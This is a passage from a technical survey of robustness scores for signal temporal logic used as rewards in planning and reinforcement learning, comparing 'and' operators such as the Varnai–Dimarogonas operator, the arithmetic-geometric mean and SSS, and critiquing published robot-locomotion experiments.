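| Scale invariance | Multiplying all margins by α ≥ 0 multiplies A by α | Switching from metres to centimetres changes nothing else |

They group idempotence with commutativity, which means that the order of the conjuncts doesn't matter.

They list the minimum as lacking both weak smoothness and shadow-lifting. By their own definition, though, it is weakly smooth, because wherever a single margin is lowest, the minimum equals that margin and its gradient is constant nearby. Of the six properties, then, it lacks only shadow-lifting.

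The formal definition of shadow-lifting applies only when all the margins are equal. *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023) describes it more broadly, as a conjunction's truth value increasing whenever a conjunct's does. *STL-Based Synthesis of Feedback Controllers Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states that log-sum-exp does not address shadowing, and introduces a smoothed sum that does but is not sound. Yet log-sum-exp meets the formal definition, because its derivative with respect to each of M equal margins is 1/M. In practice, at high sharpness, this benefit disappears once the margins differ.

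If an operator is symmetric, idempotent and smooth at a tie, it must give each of M tied margins a weight of 1/M. Raising all the margins by the same small amount raises the score by that amount, and by symmetry each margin contributes an equal share. For an "always" over 500 tied samples, a small improvement to one sample therefore raises the score by only about 1/500 as much, which noise in the reward could easily hide.

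Shadow-lifting also rules out associativity when the operator is idempotent. Associativity means that (P and Q) and R has the same score as P and (Q and R). Suppose one set of margins is 1, 1, 1 + ε and another is 1, 1 + ε, 1 + ε, where ε is small and positive. An associative operator would let us merge the equal margins in each set, reducing both to 1 and 1 + ε, so both sets would get the same score. But shadow-lifting requires the second set to score higher, because it has two margins above 1 and the first has only one. The score therefore depends on where the designer places the brackets, even when the formulas are logically equivalent.

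Some operators from other logics are associative and shadow-lifting but not idempotent. *Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2024) compares several of them. One multiplies truth values between 0 and 1, so ten conjuncts at 0.9 score 0.35 together. Another adds scores that are at most zero, so writing a requirement twice doubles its penalty.

### Sound, idempotent and smooth: at most two

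Varnai and Dimarogonas prove that no operator can be sound, idempotent and smooth everywhere. The proof needs only two margins, x and y. Suppose an operator A has all three properties.

1. Fix y at any positive value. Soundness makes A(x, y) negative when x is slightly below zero and at least zero when x = 0. Since A is continuous, A(0, y) = 0.
2. Idempotence gives A(0, 0) = 0, so A stays at zero as y rises from zero with x = 0. The derivative of A with respect to y is therefore zero at the origin. By the same argument, so is the derivative with respect to x.
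3. If a smooth function has both derivatives equal to zero at the origin, A(ε, ε)/ε approaches 0 as ε shrinks.
4. Idempotence requires A(ε, ε) = ε, so this ratio is always 1, which is a contradiction.

The proof needs smoothness only at the origin, where every margin is zero, so an operator can still be smooth elsewhere. Even without idempotence, a scale-invariant operator cannot be both sound and differentiable at the origin, because a scale-invariant function that is differentiable there must be a weighted sum of its inputs, and a weighted sum cannot be sound.

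The table shows which of the three properties several operators have.

| Operator for "and" | Sound | Idempotent | Smooth everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | Yes | Yes | No |
| Varnai–Dimarogonas operator | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mellowmin | No | Yes | Yes |
| Log-sum-exp minimum | Only a positive score is conclusive | No | Yes |
| Sparsemax minimum | Only a positive score is conclusive | No | Yes |
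| Generalized mean of Uzun and colleagues | Yes | Nearly | Yes |

Mellowmin at β = 10, for example, gives 0.016 for the margins 0.3 and −0.05, although that run misses the charger.

The operator of Uzun and colleagues shows that the loss of idempotence can be very small. If every conjunct holds, the score is close to the geometric mean of the margins. If any conjunct fails, it is close to a negative power mean, in which conjuncts that hold count as zero. A small constant c rounds off the corner where the formula changes from false to true. For two equal positive margins x, with equal weights, the score is

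(c² + x⁴)^(1/4) − √c.

With c = 10⁻⁸, the value Uzun and colleagues use, two margins of 0.3 give 0.2999. The relative loss is large only near zero, where two margins of 0.0001 give about 0.00002.

*Smooth and Exact Parameterization of Continuous-time Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) applies the same construction to continuous time and explains why the size of the score matters as well as its sign. Simpler sums and products can test whether a formula holds, but their values and gradients can be badly scaled. For example, the product of ten margins of 0.1 is 10⁻¹⁰, while their geometric mean is 0.1.

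This operator does not reward extra clearance in the opening example, because while any conjunct fails, its derivative with respect to every conjunct that holds is zero. It gives about −0.035 for margins of 0.3 and −0.05, and the score does not change if the obstacle margin rises to 1.0. But it distinguishes the two early runs that stayed 3 m from the charger. With the simplest power mean, the run that hits the obstacle scores −2.01 and the one that avoids it scores −1.98.

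### Why improvement must sometimes lower the score

An operator is monotone if raising a margin never lowers the score. Varnai and Dimarogonas show that no operator with all six of their properties is monotone, although monotonicity seems a natural requirement. The conflict appears when one margin stays at −1 and the other rises from −1 towards infinity.

Both margins start at −1, so the score is also −1 by idempotence. Shadow-lifting makes the score rise above −1 as the second margin starts to increase.

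The other properties force the score back to −1 when the second margin is very large. The argument uses margins x and 1, with x close to zero. Soundness and continuity give A(0, 1) = 0. Boundedness means that A is never below the lowest margin, so A(x, 1) ≥ x. The slope at x = 0 is therefore at least 1 from the right and at most 1 from the left. Weak smoothness requires the two slopes to match, so both are exactly 1. For a tiny violation ε, A(−ε, 1) is then almost exactly −ε.

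By scale invariance, dividing both margins by ε divides the score by ε, so A(−1, 1/ε) is almost exactly −1. As ε shrinks, the second margin, 1/ε, grows without limit. The score therefore starts at −1, rises, and then falls back towards −1.

A designer who wants a monotone score has to drop one of the six properties. The minimum is monotone but lacks shadow-lifting. Uzun and colleagues' operator is also monotone, but its constant c prevents it from being exactly idempotent or exactly scale-invariant.

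### The Varnai–Dimarogonas operator

Varnai and Dimarogonas choose to keep all six properties and accept a score that is not monotone. Let m be the lowest margin, and for each margin ρ_i let

d_i = (ρ_i − m) / m,

which is the distance from the lowest margin relative to m. With a parameter ν > 0, the score is

- if m > 0: Σ ρ_i e^(−νd_i) / Σ e^(−νd_i)
- if m < 0: Σ m e^(d_i) e^(νd_i) / Σ e^(νd_i)
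- if m = 0: 0.

When every conjunct holds, this is a weighted average of the margins, with most of the weight on the lowest. When a conjunct fails, a plain average could be positive, so the operator first replaces each margin with m e^(d_i), which is always negative and lies between m and the original margin. As ν grows, the operator approaches the minimum.

Suppose one margin is fixed at −1, the other is −0.5, and ν = 3. Then m = −1, and the second margin has d = −0.5, a replacement value of −e^(−0.5) = −0.607, and a weight of e^(−1.5) = 0.223. The score is (−1 − 0.607 × 0.223) / 1.223 = −0.93. The table gives the score for other values and adds the operator of Uzun and colleagues for comparison.

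| Other margin | Minimum | Varnai–Dimarogonas, ν = 3 | Uzun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −0.63 | −1 | −0.92 | −0.84 |
| −0.5 | −1 | −0.93 | −0.79 |
| 0 | −1 | −0.97 | −0.71 |
| 10 | −1 | −1.00 | −0.71 |

When two conjuncts fail, the Varnai–Dimarogonas score for a given worst margin is highest when the other margin is about 63% of it. For example, if the worst margin is −1, the score peaks when the other is about −0.63, and improving the other margin further lowers the reward. Because the score is scale-invariant, this ratio is the same for any worst margin.

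This can reward the wrong behaviour. If the operator joins the two conjuncts of the charger task, the early run that hits the obstacle, with margins −0.5 and −2.8, scores −2.68. A run that avoids the obstacle by 0.3 m but has the same second margin scores −2.73. The two runs tie under the minimum, but with this operator the learner would prefer the collision. In the opening example, where the margins are 0.3 and −0.05, the new operator gives −0.05 to within a billionth, so the shadowing remains.

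Varnai and Dimarogonas regard the shape of the curve as an advantage, arguing that rewarding small increases more than very large ones makes the conjuncts rise more or less together. This is plausible when the margins are close, but the collision example shows what can happen when they are far apart. A larger ν weakens both the penalty for further improvement and the credit for partial progress. With one margin at −1, the peak is −0.83 at ν = 1, −0.92 at ν = 3 and −0.97 at ν = 10.

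Where the brackets go also affects the result. At ν = 3, the margins 1, 1 and 2 give 1.02 in a single "and", but 1.05 if the designer combines the two 1s first. Anyone using this operator should therefore put all the conjuncts in one "and".

*A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) verifies parts of the theory in Rocq, a proof checker formerly called Coq. Its proofs cover both cases for shadow-lifting, whereas Varnai and Dimarogonas had worked through only one. It also verifies that the operator converges to the minimum as ν goes to infinity. In the limit, the operator becomes associative but loses shadow-lifting.

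### One experiment, with two regions to visit

Varnai and Dimarogonas tested the operator on a simulated point robot with a top speed of 1 unit per second. The robot starts midway between two circular regions of radius 0.2. The task, a version of the patrol formula, requires the robot to visit each region in every 4-second window for 10 s. It must do this with a robustness of at least 0.05 and as little control effort as possible.

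The learner can settle on one of two patterns of movement, one of which cannot reach the required robustness. To reach it with that pattern, the robot would have to travel 1.11 units between regions in one second, slightly farther than it can move in that time.

The learning method, called guided policy improvement with path integrals, adjusts a planned sequence of controls. In each iteration it samples variations of the sequence, scores the resulting trajectories and moves towards the better ones. A feedback controller can guide the search by requiring each region's margin to follow a chosen curve over time. Varnai and Dimarogonas compared strong guidance, weak guidance and none, with 25 runs for each combination of guidance and operator. They tested the minimum, their own operator with ν = 3, and the arithmetic-geometric mean, an earlier sound operator based on averages.

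| Runs that found a feasible solution | No guidance | Weak guidance | Strong guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| Varnai–Dimarogonas operator | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Arithmetic-geometric mean | 48% | 28% | 92% |

The new operator satisfied the task 20–25% sooner than the minimum, but without guidance it found a feasible solution less often. The longer version of the paper calls the minimum "clearly superior" in that setting, while the conference version by Varnai and Dimarogonas says the faster learning came without much loss of reliability.

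Both descriptions overstate the results. Without guidance, the minimum succeeded in 21 runs and the new operator in 15. If the two were equally reliable, a gap at least this large would occur in about 11% of such comparisons, according to Fisher's exact test. The speed comparison also includes only successful runs. This makes no difference with weak or strong guidance, because every run succeeded with both operators. Without guidance, the new operator may look faster partly because its ten failures are excluded.

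The arithmetic-geometric mean did worse with weak guidance than with none. Varnai and Dimarogonas suggest that it rewards increases in the margins too much and so leads the learner into the infeasible pattern. They also suspect that its jumps in value do not suit this learning method. They did not test the two explanations separately.

One small task can show that the choice of "and" operator affects how fast a learner succeeds and which solution it finds, but not which operator is better in general. The robot moves in a plane with very simple dynamics, there are only two regions, and the learner optimizes a fixed sequence of controls instead of training a neural network. Each operator also replaces the minima and maxima over time, so the results do not isolate its effect on the "and" between the two regions. Varnai and Dimarogonas call the results preliminary and recommend a wider set of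 simulations.

*Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (2026) compared logics for training neural networks to obey logical constraints, and found that those with shadow-lifting consistently did better than fuzzy logics, most of which lack it. The paper takes this as evidence that shadow-lifting helps learning, but notes that the logics' different ranges of values may explain part of the gap. The Varnai–Dimarogonas operator did worse than the paper's own logic, although both have shadow-lifting. The paper suggests that this is because the operator's gradient differs too much from that of the exact maximum.

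## Averaged and cumulative scores

Classical robustness depends only on the most extreme margin. Averaged semantics instead take a mean or sum of the margins, so every conjunct or moment affects the score. This can speed up planning, make a trajectory more tolerant of noise, or make a reward more informative. Some of these scores keep the sign of classical robustness, while others let success in one part of a formula make up for failure in another.

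### Four scores

In *Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Discrete Average Space Robustness*, Lindemann and Dimarogonas (2016) wanted a score that a planner could maximize quickly. They replaced the minimum in "always" with the mean over the window. For "until", they averaged the first condition's mean with the second condition's value at the moment it takes over. They kept the minimum for "and" and the maximum for "eventually". A mean is linear in the margins, so for linear systems and formulas without "or", the planner can fix in advance when each "eventually" should hold and then solve a convex quadratic program, which is much easier than solving a mixed-integer one.

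Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019), in *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, average over conjuncts as well as over time. They wanted to give higher scores to trajectories that meet the requirements at more time steps and by wider margins. They first scale all signals to lie between −1 and 1. For "and" or "always" over m margins, the arithmetic-geometric mean (AGM) score is

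- if every margin is positive: [(1 + ρ₁)(1 + ρ₂)…(1 + ρ_m)]^(1/m) − 1
- otherwise: the sum of the negative margins, divided by m.

"Or" and "eventually" mirror this rule. If any margin is positive, the score is the sum of the positive margins divided by m. The score always has the same sign as classical robustness.

*Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications with Smooth Cumulative Quantitative Semantics* (Haghighi, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2019) defines a positive cumulative robustness, which scores "eventually" by adding up the margins at all the moments when the condition holds. In the paper's example, a signal must be between 1 and 3 at some time within ten steps. Two signals both reach the middle of that range, so both have a classical robustness of 1, but the one that stays in the range longer has a cumulative score of 7.5 and the other 2.5. A separate negative score adds up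 the violations, because otherwise positive and negative margins would cancel.

The fourth score is the only one designed for reinforcement learning. Singh and Saha (2025), in *Reward Generation for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Formal Specifications*, give the full account of the smoothed sum that their earlier conference paper introduced. They call it SSS, for "smoothened summation subtraction". It starts from a formula for the minimum of two numbers:

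min(x, y) = (x + y − |x − y|) / 2.

For n margins, they replace |x − y| with the spread δ, the highest margin minus the lowest, and divide by n. On its own, this gives the same score, 1, to the margins 1, 1, 3 and to the margins 1, 1, 1.5. To separate such cases, they multiply the spread by erf(μδ), where erf is the error function, which rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows:

score = (sum of the margins − δ · erf(μδ)) / n.

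With μ = 0.3, the value used in the experiments, the two sets now score 1.26 and 1.14. For "or" and "eventually", the minus sign becomes a plus. A second parameter smooths the spread, but at its published value it hardly changes the result.

The table shows the results of applying these rules, without the initial scaling, to runs from earlier sections. Each run has ten samples. The narrow and wide runs must always stay at least 0.5 m from the obstacle, and the other three must eventually come within 0.2 m of the charger.

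| Score | Narrow run (satisfies) | Wide run (violates) | Touches charger once (satisfies) | Parks at charger (satisfies) | Stays 0.3 m from charger (violates) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 0.10 | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| Discrete average | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| AGM | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| Positive cumulative | 0.10 | 0 | 0.20 | 2.00 | 0 |
| SSS | 0.10 | 0.41 | −0.67 | 0.20 | −0.10 |

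The discrete average and SSS both rank the wide run above the narrow one, although the wide run violates the formula. SSS also gives a higher score to the robot that never reaches the charger than to the one that touches it once. SSS divides its penalty for a large spread by the number of samples, so over a long window the score is close to a plain mean.

### Lingering and noise

AGM and cumulative robustness both favour the robot that parks at the charger. Mehdipour and colleagues interpret their version of "eventually" to mean that the condition should be satisfied as early and for as long as possible. STL's "eventually" doesn't require this, but staying longer can be useful when something may push the robot off course.

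Mehdipour and colleagues compared the log-sum-exp and AGM scores using a simulated robot that had to visit one region between steps 1 and 5 and another between steps 6 and 10. The plan with the highest log-sum-exp score passed through the centre of each region at a single step. The AGM plan spent two steps in the first region and three in the second. When they added random noise to the planned controls, the log-sum-exp plan failed in 58% of runs and the AGM plan in 41%.

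Haghighi and colleagues found a larger difference in a task where a signal had to keep returning to each of two regions within every four steps. With noise, the controls that maximized cumulative robustness satisfied the formula in 44.9% of runs, compared with 10.5% for those that maximized smoothed classical robustness. The paper gives a 1% margin of error, which is too small for samples of 328 and 273 runs. Margins of about 5 and 4 percentage points would be more realistic, but the difference between the two results is much larger than either.

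In both tests, the controls were computed without noise and then replayed. A learned policy can react when a disturbance pushes it out of a region, so it may gain less from staying there longer. Both tasks also depend on the "eventually" operator, so each extra step in the region is another chance to succeed.

An "always" requirement fails if any single step fails, and maximizing the average margin can lower the smallest one. In an example from Lindemann and Dimarogonas, a pump must keep the water level in a tank at 1 or higher during two periods, with a limit on the total amount pumped. The plan with the highest classical robustness kept the level 0.215 above the requirement at all 14 samples. The plan with the highest average had a mean margin of 0.37, but its margin was zero at 216 s, the end of the first period. Only the planner's hard constraint that the level must never fall below 1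 kept the margin from going lower. Lindemann and Dimarogonas add such constraints because their score is not sound, but a reinforcement learner that receives only the score does not have them.

Which of two plans is safer depends on the disturbance. Ahmad (2026), in *Quantitative temporal logic for safe and robust planning, learning, and control*, compares a robot that stays 1.01 m from an obstacle throughout with one that stays 5 m away except for a single moment at 1.01 m. The required distance is 1 m, so both have a robustness of 0.01, but AGM gives the second a higher score. If there are four samples and each position has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 cm, the first robot violates the requirement in about 50% of runs and the second in about 16%. The two are equally vulnerable to a disturbance that can occur at the worst moment.

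Ahmad also builds AGM into a motion planner that grows a tree of possible paths. In a task where a wheeled robot had to visit two regions and avoid an obstacle, the planner found a path that satisfied the specification when guided by AGM, but never did with classical robustness. This suggests that the extra information helps a search, although a planner can compare many candidate paths directly, while a reinforcement learner has to infer which actions improved the score.

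Cumulative robustness would be a poor reward early in training because the positive score is zero for every run that violates the formula, just as a reward for success alone would be. Haghighi and colleagues have the same problem in planning, since the score has no useful gradient when the formula is violated. They therefore maximize smoothed classical robustness until the formula holds, then switch to the cumulative score, and finally reduce the control cost while keeping the cumulative score above a chosen level.

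### The jump in the arithmetic-geometric mean

AGM distinguishes between failing runs. Dividing distances by 10 m brings them into the required range. The early run that hits the obstacle and stays 3 m from the charger then has margins of −0.05 and −0.28, and AGM gives it −0.165. The run that clears the obstacle but gets no closer to the charger scores −0.14. The minimum gives both runs the same score, and the Varnai–Dimarogonas operator ranks them in the wrong order.

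The difficulty comes at the boundary between failure and success. Mehdipour and colleagues note that the score is not smooth there, and Ahmad writes that its two means provide "smooth transitions". In fact the score is not even continuous. Margins of −0.001 and 0.9 score −0.0005, because the rule for violations counts only the negative margin. Margins of 0.001 and 0.9 score

√(1.001 × 1.9) − 1 ≈ 0.38.

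Moving the first margin by 0.002 raises the score by 0.38. The score for "eventually" has a similar jump. If nine of ten margins are −0.8 and the tenth rises through zero, the score goes from −0.70 to 0.

As a reward, the jump works like a bonus for success, which may help a learner that has just found a run that satisfies the formula. But the size of the bonus depends on the other margins, and slight noise near the boundary can add or remove all of it. A critic must then predict very different returns for almost identical situations. Varnai and Dimarogonas suspected that such jumps contributed to AGM's low success rate in their two-region test.

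After the jump, AGM rewards raising the lower margin only mildly more than raising the higher one. At margins of 0.001 and 0.9, its derivative is 0.69 with respect to the lower margin and 0.36 with respect to the higher one. A run with margins of 0.01 and 0.9 scores 0.385, while a run with two margins of 0.3 scores only 0.3. The higher-scoring run satisfies the formula, but a disturbance slightly larger than 0.01 could make it fail.

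### When one conjunct pays for another

With AGM, a large margin in one conjunct can make up for a small positive margin in another, but never for a violation. SSS allows both. Suppose three conjuncts in a single "and" have margins 3, 3 and −0.5. The sum is 5.5 and the spread is 3.5, so with μ = 0.3 the score is

(5.5 − 3.5 × erf(1.05)) / 3 ≈ (5.5 − 3.02) / 3 ≈ 0.83.

The formula is violated, but the score is clearly positive. The score also depends on how the conditions are grouped. Singh and Saha's formula for Hopper, a one-legged robot, first joins two safety conditions and then joins the result to a condition on speed. If the speed margin is −0.5 and both safety margins are 3, the score is −0.26. If one safety margin is −0.5 instead, the score is 0.01.

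With only two conjuncts, there is a limit to how much one can pay for the other. The score exceeds the lower margin by

δ(1 − erf(μδ)) / 2,

which at μ = 0.3 is never more than 0.40. A two-way "and" with a score above 0.40 is therefore certain to hold. The excess is greatest when the margins are about 1.8 apart, and beyond that point a further rise in the higher margin lowers the score. SSS therefore makes the same mistake as the Varnai–Dimarogonas operator on the two early runs: it scores the collision −2.42 and the run that avoids the obstacle −2.51.

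Compensation can also occur within a single safety requirement. For the four-legged Ant robot, Singh and Saha require the height z of the body to stay between 0.2 m and 1 m, which gives the margins z − 0.2 and 1 − z. As the robot sinks, the first margin falls and the second rises by the same amount. At a height of zero, the margins are −0.2 and 1, and SSS gives the pair a positive score of 0.17 because the large margin below the upper limit outweighs the violation of the lower limit.

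### Whether a reward has to be sound

Singh and Saha accept that SSS is not sound. Varnai and Dimarogonas had proved that no operator can be sound, idempotent and smooth at once, and Singh and Saha argue that soundness is the property a reward can do without. A designer may write a formula too ambitious for any controller to satisfy, but a learner that tries to maximize the formula's score may still learn good behaviour. A stricter formula with negative scores and a looser one with positive scores could lead to the same policy.

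This is partly right. A constant subtracted from every reward, like the funnel, doesn't change which policy is best when all episodes have the same length, so the position of zero doesn't matter in that case. But soundness also prevents violating runs from scoring higher than satisfying ones, and that ordering does affect which policy is best. With SSS, a violating run with margins of 0.5 and −0.1 scores 0.14, while a satisfying run with margins of 0.1 and 0.1 scores 0.10. Relaxing or tightening both thresholds by the same amount shifts both scores equally, so the wrong order remains.

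A better defence of SSS is that the method was already unsound elsewhere. At every step, the learner receives the score for the most recent window, and even under the classical rules the sum of these scores can be higher for a violating run than for a satisfying one, as happened with the wide run.

The position of zero matters when an episode can end early, as one of Singh and Saha's tests probably shows. They trained Hopper to move forward without falling and varied the threshold for forward progress. With thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5, it travelled 15.9 m and 20.7 m and was safe in all 100 test runs. With the stricter thresholds of 1 and 2, it travelled −0.02 m and was safe in none.

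Singh and Saha say that the higher thresholds forced the robot to hop so fast that it fell. But the robot ended up 2 cm behind its starting point, so it had not been hopping forward at high speed, and its control cost was about 1% of the cost at a threshold of 0.5. A more likely cause is that Gym, the collection of simulated environments they used, ends a Hopper episode when the robot falls. If the robot stands still with a safety score of 0.5, SSS gives it 0.14 per step at a threshold of 0.1, but −0.16, −0.61 and −1.64 at thresholds of 0.5, 1 and 2. The more negative the reward for standing, the more the learner gains by falling immediately.

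They also prefer SSS because it is smooth, which they say makes learning more stable. But model-free methods do not differentiate the reward. A continuous reward may still be easier for a critic to predict than one with jumps, but classical robustness is continuous too.

### Six locomotion tasks

Singh and Saha compared SSS with classical robustness, AGM, log-sum-exp and the Varnai–Dimarogonas operator, which they call SoftMax. They used soft actor-critic to train controllers for six simulated robots (HalfCheetah, Hopper, Ant, Walker, Swimmer and Humanoid). Each formula requires the robot to exceed a modest speed at some time in a short window. Every robot except HalfCheetah must also keep its height or joint angles within limits. Hopper, for example, must exceed 0.5 m/s within 15 steps and stay within its safety limits for 20 steps.

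They tested each trained controller with 100 random seeds. The table below gives the mean distance in metres, the number of test runs in which the safety conditions held throughout, and the average classical robustness over the run.

| Score used in training | Hopper | Ant | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 12.08; 99; 0.68 | 34.97; 99; 0.32 | −1.59; 100; 0.37 |
| AGM | 12.72; 0; 0.58 | 40.04; 100; 0.31 | 0.78; 100; 0.00 |
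| Log-sum-exp | 0.02; 0; −0.26 | 0.32; 100; 0.21 | 0.25; 100; −0.06 |
| Varnai–Dimarogonas | 13.99; 100; 0.69 | 38.61; 100; 0.32 | 0.05; 3; 0.07 |
| SSS | 17.25; 100; 0.69 | 85.03; 100; 0.30 | 7.18; 99; 0.37 |

SSS produced the longest distance on all six robots. It reached 542 m with HalfCheetah, compared with 471 m for the best alternative, 18.7 m with Walker, compared with 8.6 m, and 26.8 m with Humanoid, compared with 18.4 m. SSS was also safe in at least 99 of 100 runs on every robot with safety conditions.

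However, the formulas require speed only up to a threshold, and the other policies often met it. On Ant, the classical policy had a slightly higher average robustness than the SSS policy while covering less than half the distance. Going faster would have done little to raise its reward. Ant's two height margins add up to 0.8, so the lower one can never exceed 0.4. Once the speed margin passes 0.4, at 0.6 m/s, extra speed no longer raises the minimum. SSS continues to reward extra speed until the speed margin is about 1.8 above the safety score, or roughly 2.4 m/s. A standard Ant episode lasts 50 s, so the classical and SSS policies averaged about 0.7 and 1.7 m/s, which fits this explanation. SSS therefore suits a designer who wants the robot to run fast, although the formula only requires it to reach the threshold.

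The Swimmer results are a better argument for averaging. The classical policy tied for the highest average robustness but drifted 1.59 m backwards. The formula requires a forward speed above 0.1 m/s at some time in each 15-step window, which a robot can achieve with brief surges while wriggling back and forth. SSS replaces the maximum speed in the window with something close to the mean, so brief surges are no longer enough. SSS led to the intended behaviour because this replacement changed the meaning of "eventually". With longer training, the SSS swimmer improved further, to about 12.7 m.

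The safety results are weaker evidence that soundness is unnecessary, because Gym ends an episode when Hopper, Walker, Ant or Humanoid falls or leaves its allowed height range. A robot that earns positive rewards therefore loses any later reward when it falls, however the fall itself is scored. Swimmer is the only robot with safety conditions but no such early ending, and SSS was safe there in 99 runs. Soundness did not guarantee safety either, since AGM was safe in none of the Hopper runs and the Varnai–Dimarogonas operator in only three of the Swimmer runs, though both scores are sound.

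Some of the paper's claims go beyond its own results. It says that only SSS could produce a useful controller on Hopper, Swimmer and Humanoid. But on Hopper, the classical policy moved 12 m and was safe in 99 runs, and the Varnai–Dimarogonas policy moved 14 m and was safe in 100. On Humanoid, AGM moved 18.4 m and was safe in all 100. The paper also names Ant and Humanoid as the only robots on which SSS did not have the highest average robustness, but on Walker, SSS averaged 0.59 and the classical policy 0.71.

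The choice of parameters also favours SSS in the comparison. Singh and Saha tried different values of μ and of the smoothing parameter on these six robots and kept the ones that gave the longest distances. For the rival scores, they used values from earlier papers, including a sharpness of β = 1 for log-sum-exp, which is far too low for this purpose. Hopper's "always" covers 21 samples, and its angle margin cannot exceed 1, so the log-sum-exp score cannot exceed 1 − ln(21) ≈ −2.0. If the software follows the printed formula, even a perfect hop earns a negative reward at every step, and the learner does best by falling immediately. The Hopper trained with log-sum-exp moved 2 cm and failed the safety conditions in every run.

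The reported spread in distance comes from testing one controller repeatedly, so it doesn't show how much the result would vary if training were repeated. HalfCheetah trained with SSS for one million steps travelled 542 m in the main comparison and 416 m in a test of longer training. The second distance is shorter than the 471 m of the Varnai–Dimarogonas policy. The two runs may have used different formulas, though, since average robustness was 12 in the first and 200 in the second. A value of 200 is about half the final distance, as expected if the formula set a condition on position instead of speed. The paper lists its formulas with conditions on speed but uses position in some of its explanations.

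The paper's table of properties also contains errors. It lists log-sum-exp as lacking shadow-lifting, although log-sum-exp meets the formal definition used in the paper. It also lists log-sum-exp as always lying between the lowest and highest margins, but for margins of 0.3 and 0.05 at β = 1 its score is −0.53, which is below both. AGM does always lie between them, but the table lists it as lacking this property.

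The entry for AGM seems to be based on a faulty example. For the first step of a Hopper run, the three margins are −0.44, 0.52 and 0.90, and the paper reports an AGM score of −2.01, which it cites as evidence that AGM can fall below the lowest margin. But no AGM score can be below −1, and the printed formula gives −0.15 if all three margins are in one "and", or −0.22 if the safety conditions are joined first. The log-sum-exp value is also wrong, because the paper reports −0.03 and the formula gives −0.94. The time windows are unlikely to explain these differences, because the classical score for the same step is exactly −0.44. If the training software computed the scores the same way, the experiment did not compare SSS with the published versions of AGM and log-sum-exp.

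## Predicate scale, unbounded margins and saturation

Every score described so far is computed from margins that depend on how the designer writes each predicate. Two formulas can therefore be true of exactly the same trajectories but lead to different robot behavior.

### Many functions for one predicate

A predicate is true where its function is at least zero. Varnai and Dimarogonas place no other condition on the function, so many functions can express the same predicate. For "at least 0.5 m from the obstacle", let f be the distance minus 0.5 m. Then 10f and f³ have the same sign as f everywhere, but the margins at 0.8 m are 0.3 for f, 3 for 10f and 0.027 for f³. The cube is also nearly flat close to the boundary, with a slope of 0.03 at 0.6 m compared with 1 for f, so a planner that follows derivatives gets little guidance where the condition is about to fail.

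Cubing every margin in a formula doesn't change how the minimum and maximum rank trajectories, because cubing never changes which of two numbers is larger. Cubing the margins of only some conjuncts can change the order. Suppose run A has margins of 0.3 for the obstacle (f) and 0.05 for the charger (g), and run B has 0.1 for both. Run B ranks higher at first, with a minimum of 0.1 against 0.05. If the designer cubes only f, the minimum becomes 0.027 for run A and 0.001 for run B, so run A ranks higher.

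| Functions used | Robustness of run A | Robustness of run B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| f and g | 0.05 | 0.10 | B |
| 10f and g | 0.05 | 0.10 | B |
| f³ and g | 0.027 | 0.001 | A |
| f and 10g | 0.30 | 0.10 | A |

### Metres and millimetres

Changing units can have the same effect. Suppose a robot must always stay at least 0.5 m from an obstacle and never exceed 1 m/s. The table shows two runs, with the speed margin first in metres per second and then in millimetres per second.

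| Run | Distance margin | Speed margin | Minimum using m/s | Minimum using mm/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful: closest 0.8 m, top speed 0.9 m/s | 0.3 | 0.1 or 100 | 0.1, from speed | 0.3, from distance |
| Reckless: closest 0.2 m, top speed 1.1 m/s | −0.3 | −0.1 or −100 | −0.3, from distance | −100, from speed |

The new unit changes which conjunct sets the minimum in both runs. The conjunct whose robustness is larger in magnitude sets the minimum when both conjuncts fail, but has no effect on it when both hold. If only one conjunct fails, it sets the minimum in any unit.

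When speed is measured in millimetres per second, moving away from the obstacle raises the reckless robot's reward only once its top speed is within 0.3 mm/s of the limit. After that, the reward depends almost entirely on distance, and the careful robot gains nothing by slowing down further. This choice of unit in effect puts obeying the speed limit ahead of improving the clearance, which the designer may not have intended.

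Scale invariance, one of the six properties that Varnai and Dimarogonas want, does not prevent this, because it covers only multiplying all the margins by the same factor. Switching only the speed to millimetres per second multiplies the speed margin by 1,000 and leaves the other unchanged. This changes which conjunct determines the minimum, even though the minimum is scale-invariant.

The geometric mean is a partial exception. Multiplying one of two positive margins by 1,000 multiplies their geometric mean by about 32 in every run, so the ranking doesn't change. Uzun and colleagues' operator is close to a geometric mean when every conjunct holds, so units hardly affect how it ranks satisfying runs. For failing runs it is close to a power mean, so its ranking of them depends on the units.

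### When one conjunct sets the reward throughout training

Li and colleagues warn that the reward is sensitive to scale because the minimum depends only on the worst sub-task. If one sub-task's robustness varies on a different scale from the rest, the learner may optimize only that sub-task. They rescaled the gripper's margins by hand in their toast-placing task for this reason.

A conjunct can also set the minimum because its largest possible margin is small. In the cart-pole task from the first section, the cart's margin never exceeds 0.1. If the designer measures the pole's angle in degrees, with a limit of 12°, a pole leaning at 11.9° still has a margin of 0.1, so when the cart is centred the reward is the same as for an upright pole. In radians the limit is 0.209, and the pole starts to lower the reward at about 6.3°.

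Singh and Saha observe this pattern in their walking robots. The safety margins stay within a fixed range while the speed margin can keep growing, so the safety conditions usually set the minimum. The reward curve can therefore stay nearly flat even when the robot's speed changes greatly.

### Paying for more than the formula requires

A margin with no upper limit rewards exceeding the requirement when no bounded conjunct caps the score. This happens when the formula has only one condition, and can also happen when the score averages over conjuncts.

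Singh and Saha's formula for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, has no safety condition and only requires a speed above 0.1 m/s at some time within ten steps. The policy trained with classical robustness covered 308 m per test run. Its average robustness was 7.3, so its top speed in each window averaged about 7.4 m/s, or 74 times the threshold.

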